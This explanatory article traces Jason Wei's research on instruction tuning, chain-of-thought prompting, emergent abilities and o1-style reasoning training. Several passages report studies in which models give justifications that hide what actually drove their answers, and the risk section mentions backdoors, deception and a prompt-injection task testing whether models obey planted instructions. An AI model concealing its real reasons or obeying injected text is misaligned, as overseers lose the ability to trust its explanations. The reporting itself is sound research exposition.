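# Jason Wei on emergent abilities, chain-of-thought and the pace of AI progress

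## Work at Google: instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting (2020–2022)

Jason Wei is an AI researcher who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Meta before the data company Mercor announced him as its chief scientist in November 2026. At Google he helped develop two methods that became standard practice: training a language model to follow instructions, and getting it to write out its reasoning before it answers. His later public claims about abilities that appear suddenly in large models and about which tasks AI will master first grew out of that work.

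### Basic concepts

A language model learns by predicting each next word in a very large body of text from the words before it (strictly, each next token, which may be a piece of a word). Wei argues in *Six intuitions about large language models* that next-word prediction is many tasks at once, since finishing a list of zoo animals requires vocabulary and finishing "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires arithmetic. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM (2022) has 540 billion.

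Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the model's input without changing its parameters; zero-shot prompting gives no examples. Finetuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training makes those that receive higher rewards more likely. An eval, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Chain-of-thought research relied most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021.

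### Early work

Wei began in medical imaging at Dartmouth College, where he worked on software for reading microscope slides of tissue and made a benchmark of such images that, by his own count, drew about 40 citations. He switched to language when the work attracted little attention. An early language paper, on "easy data augmentation" or EDA (2019), enlarged small training sets by swapping in synonyms and by inserting, moving or deleting words at random. It gathered more than a thousand citations, but Wei wrote in a later blog post, *Research I enjoy*, that the method improves performance by a few percent and that much of this gain disappears with plenty of data or a pre-trained model. He called the topic of a 2021 paper combining information theory with language modelling "too narrow for my taste", and concluded that a narrow topic limits a project's impact however well the researcher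 carries it out. Of the three papers he looked back on fondly, one scaled up instruction tuning and another introduced chain-of-thought prompting.

### Instruction tuning: FLAN, Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5

GPT-3 did many tasks well when the prompt included examples, but much worse when it included only a request, probably because a bare request looks unlike most of the model's training text. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Maarten Bosma and colleagues tried to close this gap by finetuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They called the procedure instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN. Bosma had the original idea. Wei designed and ran the ablation studies, which remove one part of the method at a time to see what it contributed, and wrote most of the paper with Bosma and Quoc Le.

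The team collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by task, such as translation or reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand to turn examples into requests in ordinary language. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so film reviews labeled by sentiment also produced requests to write a review. They then finetuned LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, for about 60 hours.

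Wei and his colleagues wanted to measure how well the model performed on types of task it had not been trained on, so they held out whole clusters of similar datasets rather than single datasets. To test natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they trained a version of FLAN without any inference data, and also left out paraphrase data because it is so similar. They therefore had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested.

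With no examples in either model's prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10, it beat GPT-3 even when only GPT-3 was given examples. Both counts slightly overstate FLAN's performance because they use whichever template had scored best on a development set. The instructions mattered, since scores on unseen tasks were much lower when the team finetuned on the same data without them or with only the dataset's name in their place. But the method did little for tasks that already look like next-word prediction. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such tasks, which tested commonsense reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to. Instruction tuning also made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. The team guessed that learning roughly forty tasks might have used up the smaller models' capacity.

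A scaled-up successor followed in late 2022. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*, write that it used more tasks, mixed prompts with and without examples, and included some training data with the reasoning written out. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, counts 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and reports that the tuned Flan-PaLM outperformed plain PaLM by 9.4% on average. The extra training took 0.2% of the computation used to train PaLM. The researchers tested on four held-out suites, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Flan-U-PaLM, a variant with a short extra round of pre-training, reached 75.4% on MMLU, then a record.

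Google also released Flan-T5, a family of openly licensed models. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists sizes from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), including Wei, used the 3-billion-parameter version to test parts of the training method separately. With examples in the prompt, it scored 52.4% on MMLU, against 47.1% for OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model 58 times its size. Performance on held-out tasks rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before all 1,836 tasks were included. These results seem to conflict with the 2021 finding that instruction tuning harms small models. The size threshold in the 2021 paper was probably specific to its training mix and model family rather than a property of instruction tuning in general.

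### How chain-of-thought prompting works

A model that has to answer immediately must do all its working while predicting a single token. Wei illustrates this with a multiple-choice question that asks for the square of ((8−2)×3+4)³/8. The bracket equals 22, its cube is 10,648, an eighth of that is 1,331, and the square of 1,331 is 1,771,561. The model has to work all this out while predicting the next token, which must be A, B or C. If it can write down the intermediate results first, it predicts each one from text that already includes the earlier ones.

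Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get large models to reason step by step. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With standard few-shot prompting, where the prompt shows other problems with only their final answers, the model gives the wrong answer, 27. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include the working. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out the apple problem in the same way, saying that 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9. The method involved no finetuning, and Wei and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples for four of the study's five maths benchmarks.

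The effect depended heavily on the model's size. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that Wei and colleagues report for three model families:

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
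| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best was 55%, from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had finetuned on GSM8K and paired with a second model trained to check solutions. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did slightly worse than when they answered directly, which is why Wei later cited chain of thought as an example of an emergent ability. According to the paper, gains begin at around 100 billion parameters, but in its own results chain of thought already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

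Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on problems with more steps. On one-step arithmetic problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without it, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. GPT-3 also fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The gain was much larger on a toy task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, joined together. After seeing worked examples with only two-word names, PaLM 540B solved 63% of four-word cases, while with standard prompting it solved none.

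### What the ablations rule out

A chain of thought contains an equation, takes up extra tokens and mentions relevant facts, and any of these might have explained the gain, so the team tested them separately. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% of problems with standard prompting and 14.3% with the full chain.

When the examples showed only the equation before the answer, the model solved 5.4%. So the hard part of these problems is turning the story into an equation, and the benefit of a full chain comes from more than having an equation to work out. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points at ping pong in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Prompted for an equation, the model confused minutes with points, wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, and gave the result as 6. That equation actually equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With a full chain, the model worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then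 added the 4. On easier benchmarks, the equation alone helped.

To test whether extra computation alone was enough, the researchers had the model print a row of dots before answering. It solved 6.4% of the problems, no better than the baseline. This is good evidence that the content of the steps matters, but it isn't conclusive. The row was only as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, far shorter than a chain of thought, and no one had trained the model to use dots.

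Finally, they put the reasoning after the answer, and the score was 6.1%. The worked examples helped only when the reasoning came first, so the model's answer must in some way draw on the steps it has already written. If the examples had helped only by calling up relevant knowledge, the order should have made little difference.

The team also read LaMDA's chains of thought. Of 50 that led to a correct answer, all but one or two were sound. Of 50 that led to a wrong answer, 46% were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or a missing step, and the rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or lost coherence. In arithmetic, example chains by three different writers all comfortably beat the baseline. The wording of the examples mattered more on some other tasks, such as tracking whether a coin is still heads up, where one writer's examples gave 99.6% accuracy and another's 71.4%.

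### Precursors and variants

Researchers had used intermediate steps before 2022. Ling and colleagues trained a model to write out rationales for algebra problems in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues, who made GSM8K, finetuned GPT-3 on written solutions. The closest earlier work is the "scratchpad" of Nye and colleagues (2021), in which a model writes down the intermediate states of a program line by line. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that scratchpads had already worked with few-shot prompting as well as with finetuning, though mainly for programs. Wei's team showed that steps written in ordinary language also worked, over a wide range of tasks and without further training.

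Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that a simple instruction can produce the same behaviour without examples. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits the phrase "Let's think step by step" with making the technique easy to use. Wei's Google colleagues developed another method, least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a hard problem into subproblems and solves them in order. Wei also helped to create MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems in several languages. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that language models showed complex reasoning in more than one language on this benchmark.

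### Self-consistency

The first chain-of-thought experiments generated one chain per question, choosing the most likely token at every step, so a single mistake could spoil the answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead had the model choose its tokens with some randomness. They drew 40 different chains for each question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

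Voting across several chains of thought raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of Codex, OpenAI's code-trained relative of GPT-3, from 60.1% to 78.0%. A weak 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that chain brought no further improvement (74.1% for PaLM), because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

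*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why voting works. If a model gets a question right in more than half of its independent attempts, the majority answer becomes almost certain to be correct as the number of attempts grows. Even a success rate of 30% can be enough if the wrong answers scatter, but if 40% of the chains agree on one mistake, more samples only make that mistake more likely to win the vote. The method also uses forty times the computation, and it needs answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. The guide nonetheless treats this statistical argument as the foundation of test-time scaling, the practice of improving answers by using more computation while a model answers.

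### BIG-Bench Hard

Wei's other benchmark from this period, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), is a subset of BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of over 200 tasks. Suzgun, Wei and colleagues (2022) discarded tasks that had too few examples, no human scores, or answers that a program could not mark by multiple choice or exact match (credit only if the whole answer is right). They also discarded tasks on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, which left 23. With chain-of-thought prompts, models beat the average rater on 17 of them, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022).

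The earlier failures came from models answering directly, so much of what had looked like a limit of the models was a limit of the prompts. The result is weaker as a comparison with people. The bar was an average rater, not an expert, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder replacement, points out that most of the problems take only a few steps and that some have shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, for instance, a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle. Wei also wrote, in a blog post on evals, that some BBH tasks, such as recommending films or closing brackets, supported no substantive conclusion about a model's intelligence.

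### Do the written steps reflect the computation?

Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as an "interpretable window" on how a model might have reached its answer, but left open whether the network was really reasoning. They had noticed that on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, models much more often reached the right answer through incorrect steps.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that worked examples with invalid reasoning raised scores on BBH about as much as valid ones. The examples seem to teach a model the form of an answer more than any rule of inference. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's stated steps reflect how it reaches its answer. They arranged the examples in the prompt so that the right option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions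 and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern.

Models trained to reason at length are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they don't do it reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39% of the time.

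These findings are compatible with the 2022 ablations. A model that cannot solve a long problem directly needs its written steps, and an error in them will tend to affect the answer. A model can follow a hint without written steps, so its chain of thought can give a different explanation for the answer. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how a model did a hard calculation than of why it preferred one option to another.

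### Prompting models that already reason

The models tested in 2022 had mostly learned to write out their reasoning from web text or a prompt, though Flan-PaLM's training data already included chains of thought. When Longpre and colleagues removed chains of thought from Flan-T5's training data, its zero-shot score on BBH with chain-of-thought prompts dropped from 33.9% to 18.2%. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length by default. Wei now holds, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, that letting a model learn from its own attempts at maths problems works better than finetuning it on chains of thought written by people.

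In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke and colleagues asked several models difficult science questions with and without a request to think step by step. Models with built-in reasoning gained little or no accuracy from the request and took 20 to 80% longer to answer. The other models improved on average, but their answers became more variable, and the request sometimes led them to miss questions they otherwise got right.

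## Emergent abilities and the dispute over how they are measured (2022–2026)

Chain-of-thought prompting made small models slightly worse and large ones much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many similar results in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

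The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. That doesn't strictly follow from the definition, since an ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones might still lie on a predictable curve. Much of the later dispute is about this inference.

### Two kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero in smaller versions and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA's rose at 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while DeepMind's Chinchilla (70 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) did substantially better.

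Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at a larger scale. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

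The rest of the evidence concerns methods that help only above a certain model size, including chain-of-thought prompting, instruction tuning and the scratchpad. That size can vary widely between methods, and the scratchpad began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

Wei later wrote that the paper "has no experiments" and that its contribution was to present existing results together in a digestible way, though its appendices do re-analyse published data. Two co-authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand into emergent and not emergent, and the paper acknowledges that "near-random" is a matter of judgment. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The share was fairly low for arithmetic, the source of some of the first examples. Wei also published a list of 137 emergent abilities, but 118 of them are BIG-Bench tasks or single MMLU subjects,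 so the list is less varied than its length suggests.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" says that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may be the reason, though nobody had tested the effect of each difference between the models.

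### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Researchers can forecast a model's overall loss quite well. They usually measure cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that comes next. Wei notes that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

Wei reconciles the smooth fall in overall loss with sudden jumps in ability by treating that loss as a weighted average over a huge number of tasks. When loss falls from 4 to 3, grammar may not improve at all, because the model has already mastered it, while maths improves a lot. In a 2024 lecture, *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, Wei gives maths an illustrative weight of 0.0001 in overall accuracy, so raising maths accuracy from 0 to 100% would add only a hundredth of a percentage point to the total. The lecture's example of a jump is a prompt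 to translate an English sentence into Spanish. The two smallest GPT-3 models repeat the English, and the next larger model translates it.

The averaging argument shows that individual tasks can jump while the total stays smooth, but it doesn't explain why any single task should jump. The 2022 paper offers only guesses, for instance that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with at least as many layers, or that a test of facts may need a model with enough parameters to store them.

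### The case that the jumps are a mirage

The best-known challenge came in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as it grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has n tokens and the scoring rule is exact match, the model scores only when all n are right, which happens with probability of roughly pⁿ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p. For an answer of ten tokens:

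| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while exact match stays near zero and then climbs. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would probably score zero and appear unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula falsely assumes errors on different tokens are independent, but it reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

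They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead of requiring an exact match, the jump turned into steady improvement. When they kept exact match but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

On BIG-Bench, they found that at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

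Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also deliberately created sudden jumps in measured ability in vision models, where nobody had reported any. A simple network that compresses and reconstructs images improves smoothly with size. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a model credit only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

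The arithmetic experiments are strong evidence, because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is weaker evidence, because most of the jumps would appear under commonly used metrics whatever caused them. The figure means little without the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in general, and they had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla.

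Part of their argument was already in the 2022 paper, which warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. Its appendix reported that cross-entropy loss improved on all six BIG-Bench tasks it examined, at model sizes where the scores were still close to chance.

### Wei's replies

Wei defended the concept in a May 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One of his replies to critics is that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. That is a good reason to keep reporting exact match, but it has no bearing on whether the model itself changes abruptly.

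Wei also argued that a smooth metric matters a great deal if it lets researchers predict the jump in the metric they care about. He said there was no substantial evidence of this yet, which was fair in 2023. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in Quanta Magazine (2024), similarly said that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

A more direct reply is that on some tasks, even the cross-entropy loss curve bends sharply as models get larger. Wei's example is transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet. Loss gives credit for partial progress, so the arithmetic of exact match can't explain the bend, but the example covers only one task and a handful of LaMDA models. Wei also pointed to tasks where performance jumps under metrics that give partial credit. In BIG-Bench, these metrics include BLEU and ROUGE, which score overlapping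 words, and simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these two also exaggerate small improvements.

Other critics blamed the logarithmic model-size axis in the plots. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Another objection was that the curve would look smooth with enough model sizes in between. Wei answered that it might, but that scores would still be flat below some size, and extending a flat line doesn't predict a rise. He is right about forecasting, but exact match produces the same flat stretch from a steadily rising p, so a flat stretch isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

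### U-shaped scaling and flipped labels

Wei's post ends with tasks on which models get worse with size before they get better. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, had given awards to eleven entries. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all eleven on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose on six.

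They suggest that such tasks contain a distractor. One of the eleven tells the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998 + 109. The right answer is 9. A weak model guesses, a better one does the sum, gets 1,107 and answers 1, and an even better one should follow the instruction. PaLM had not reached that last stage, since this was one of the four tasks on which performance still got worse as the model grew. With one worked example in the prompt, the curve for this task became flat and the curves for the other three became U-shaped.

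A U-shaped curve is harder to attribute to exact-match scoring, which can distort a steady improvement but can't turn it into a decline. However, the curves cover only four sizes of PaLM, and on several tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. Wei's post also shows performance recovering with GPT-4 on a contest task, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' paper, questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors.

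The flipped-label experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested whether models learn from the examples in a prompt or rely on their earlier training. Google researchers reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples still scores well, while one that follows them scores below 50%.

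When every label was reversed, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM's fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's score dropped only to chance, and small models barely changed their answers. In a related test with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", PaLM scored at chance on one inference task with 8 and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion.

Wei concludes that language models learn from the pairs in a prompt only if the models are large enough. Size is not the whole explanation. The researchers count even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaves like the small models, which makes the claim partly circular. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM in the same sizes, never fell below chance.

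### Whether the change is sudden

Whether jumps in performance exist, whether they are sudden and whether anyone can forecast them are separate questions. Both sides accept that on many benchmarks large models succeed where small ones score at or near chance. They still disagree about whether the jumps are sudden, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes that question as contested.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the twelve datasets, but on the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks) they stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2.

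For MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the team also tried continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice stayed flat up to the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, although Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. The threshold therefore holds for the first metric but only partly for the second. Scores rose gradually beyond it, so improvement seems to start late but not suddenly.

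Most scaling curves show a single training run at each size, which may explain many of the jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A curve drawn through single runs can therefore jump even though the odds of success change slowly.

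The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, which counts against the mirage explanation. They also made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly reset each at random, and retrained them on text that included some MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, one group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other scored 25% or more. Part of an apparent jump in knowledge on MMLU may therefore be a jump in following the format. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size even though the successful runs did not get worse, so a U-shaped curve can also come from changes in how often runs succeed.

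Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause of emergent abilities inside the models. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. In a given run, the probability of the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies. The timing of this rise varied randomly between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models.

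The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it showed most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real and sudden change, since they measured it by probability and could produce it themselves. But the change occurred during training and involved very simple skills, and a sudden change in one run is compatible with a smooth average over many runs.

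### Whether anyone can forecast it

Loss is the obvious basis for forecasting abilities because it is itself predictable. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found would help, but someone has to train a model past a threshold to find it. Du and colleagues conclude that the performance of models with higher loss is not enough to predict these abilities.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Not all of the other 28 were emergent, since some got worse, some were noisy and some had no trend. Results on the same task could also differ between laboratories' set-ups. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other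 things.

Finetuning is a more promising approach. Finetuning small models on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would, and researchers can use that shift to estimate the scale at which it will appear without finetuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports accurate predictions for models with up to four times the compute. By contrast, Wei remarked in 2023 that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Fourfold is still a short lead, since the step from PaLM's middle size to its largest was nearly ninefold.

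Researchers can forecast an ability much more precisely when they know the mechanism behind it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed an attention pattern focused on the previous token, a known building block for copying repeated sequences. The timing of this pattern almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the pattern typically formed about 15% of the training run before copying did. In a language designed to make the pattern useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn to copy. A rule that checked more of the mechanism gave none. For most abilities that people worry about, nobody knows a comparable building block.

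### Use in arguments about risk

If abilities can appear that nobody trained for, so can harmful behaviour. The 2022 paper's section on emergent risks mentions backdoors, inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content. In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a summary for general readers, Wei asks whether some risky behaviours might exist only in future models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, journalists and members of Congress have also discussed claims of emergent capabilities, often with some confusion about what the term means.

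Schaeffer and colleagues take their definition from the 2022 paper, and their introduction describes the worry that larger models might "one day, without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities". *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a later article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites their mirage paper to argue that people would notice such dangers well in advance.

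The metric critique supports only part of that reassurance. By the arithmetic above, if a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 50% to 95% on each step goes from completing one attempt in a thousand to completing six in ten. The harm depends on completed attacks, so the danger can rise quickly even if the underlying skill grows steadily. Evaluators can get earlier warning by scoring each step and running enough trials to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero, but only for attacks they have thought to test.

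Performance trends can also reverse as models grow. On the Inverse Scaling contest's prompt injection task, which tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in its input, larger models did better up to a point and then worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the improvement to continue.

The experiments on training runs renew some of the original worry because they show abrupt changes under continuous measures too. However, they involve small models and simple skills. A complex ability such as breaking into a network probably draws on many such skills, and if a model learns them at different times, the ability could improve much more gradually than any single skill.

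## Work at OpenAI: trained reasoning, browsing agents and benchmarks (2023–2025)

Wei moved from Google to OpenAI in early 2023. In the 2024 lecture on scaling paradigms, he presented emergent abilities as the product of one kind of scaling, better next-word prediction, and argued that AI now needed another kind. He defined scaling as moving along a continuous axis, usually compute, data or model size, and expecting sustained improvement. Scaling is attractive because researchers can keep improving a model without a new idea each time, even if every step is expensive.

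### Why next-word prediction was not enough

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question, and Wei wanted the computation to grow with the difficulty. He accepted that a single pass through the network might in principle be enough for hard problems, but thought that in practice the extra computation should resemble the text the model learned from. That would help explain why rows of dots did not improve performance in the 2022 ablation.

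Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model spend more tokens on a hard question, but Wei saw it as limited by the text models learn from. Most reasoning on the internet is a finished solution with the dead ends removed, so a model that imitates it sees few examples of someone picking an approach, noticing that it is wrong and trying something else. Wei called this missing material the inner "stream of thought". His answer was a second paradigm, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

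The lecture includes no experiment that isolates the effect of polished text. The limits of majority voting were a separate reason to want a new method. According to Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, sampling many short chains of thought and taking the most common answer raised the score of Google's Minerva model on the MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

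### o1: learning to reason by reinforcement

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained this way, in September 2024. OpenAI lists Wei as one of 21 "foundational contributors", followed by well over a hundred other names, and Wei described the model on a slide as the "work of most of the company".

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) only outlines the training. The model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning improves that chain, and the model learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one isn't working. *o1 a technical primer*, an article on the Alignment Forum, concludes that o1 searches within its chain of thought, without an explicit search algorithm (a separate program that explores a tree of possible steps).

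OpenAI did not disclose what earned the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a later Chinese model with a published method, shows one way such training can work. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and a program checks the final answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. According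 to Stanford CS224R, R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training.

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. These are the percentages it reports for a single attempt and for a majority vote over 64 attempts:

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, vote | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, vote |
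|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o's AIME score is 12% in the main text of the announcement, between the two figures in the appendix. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 samples per problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function, a score that would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States.

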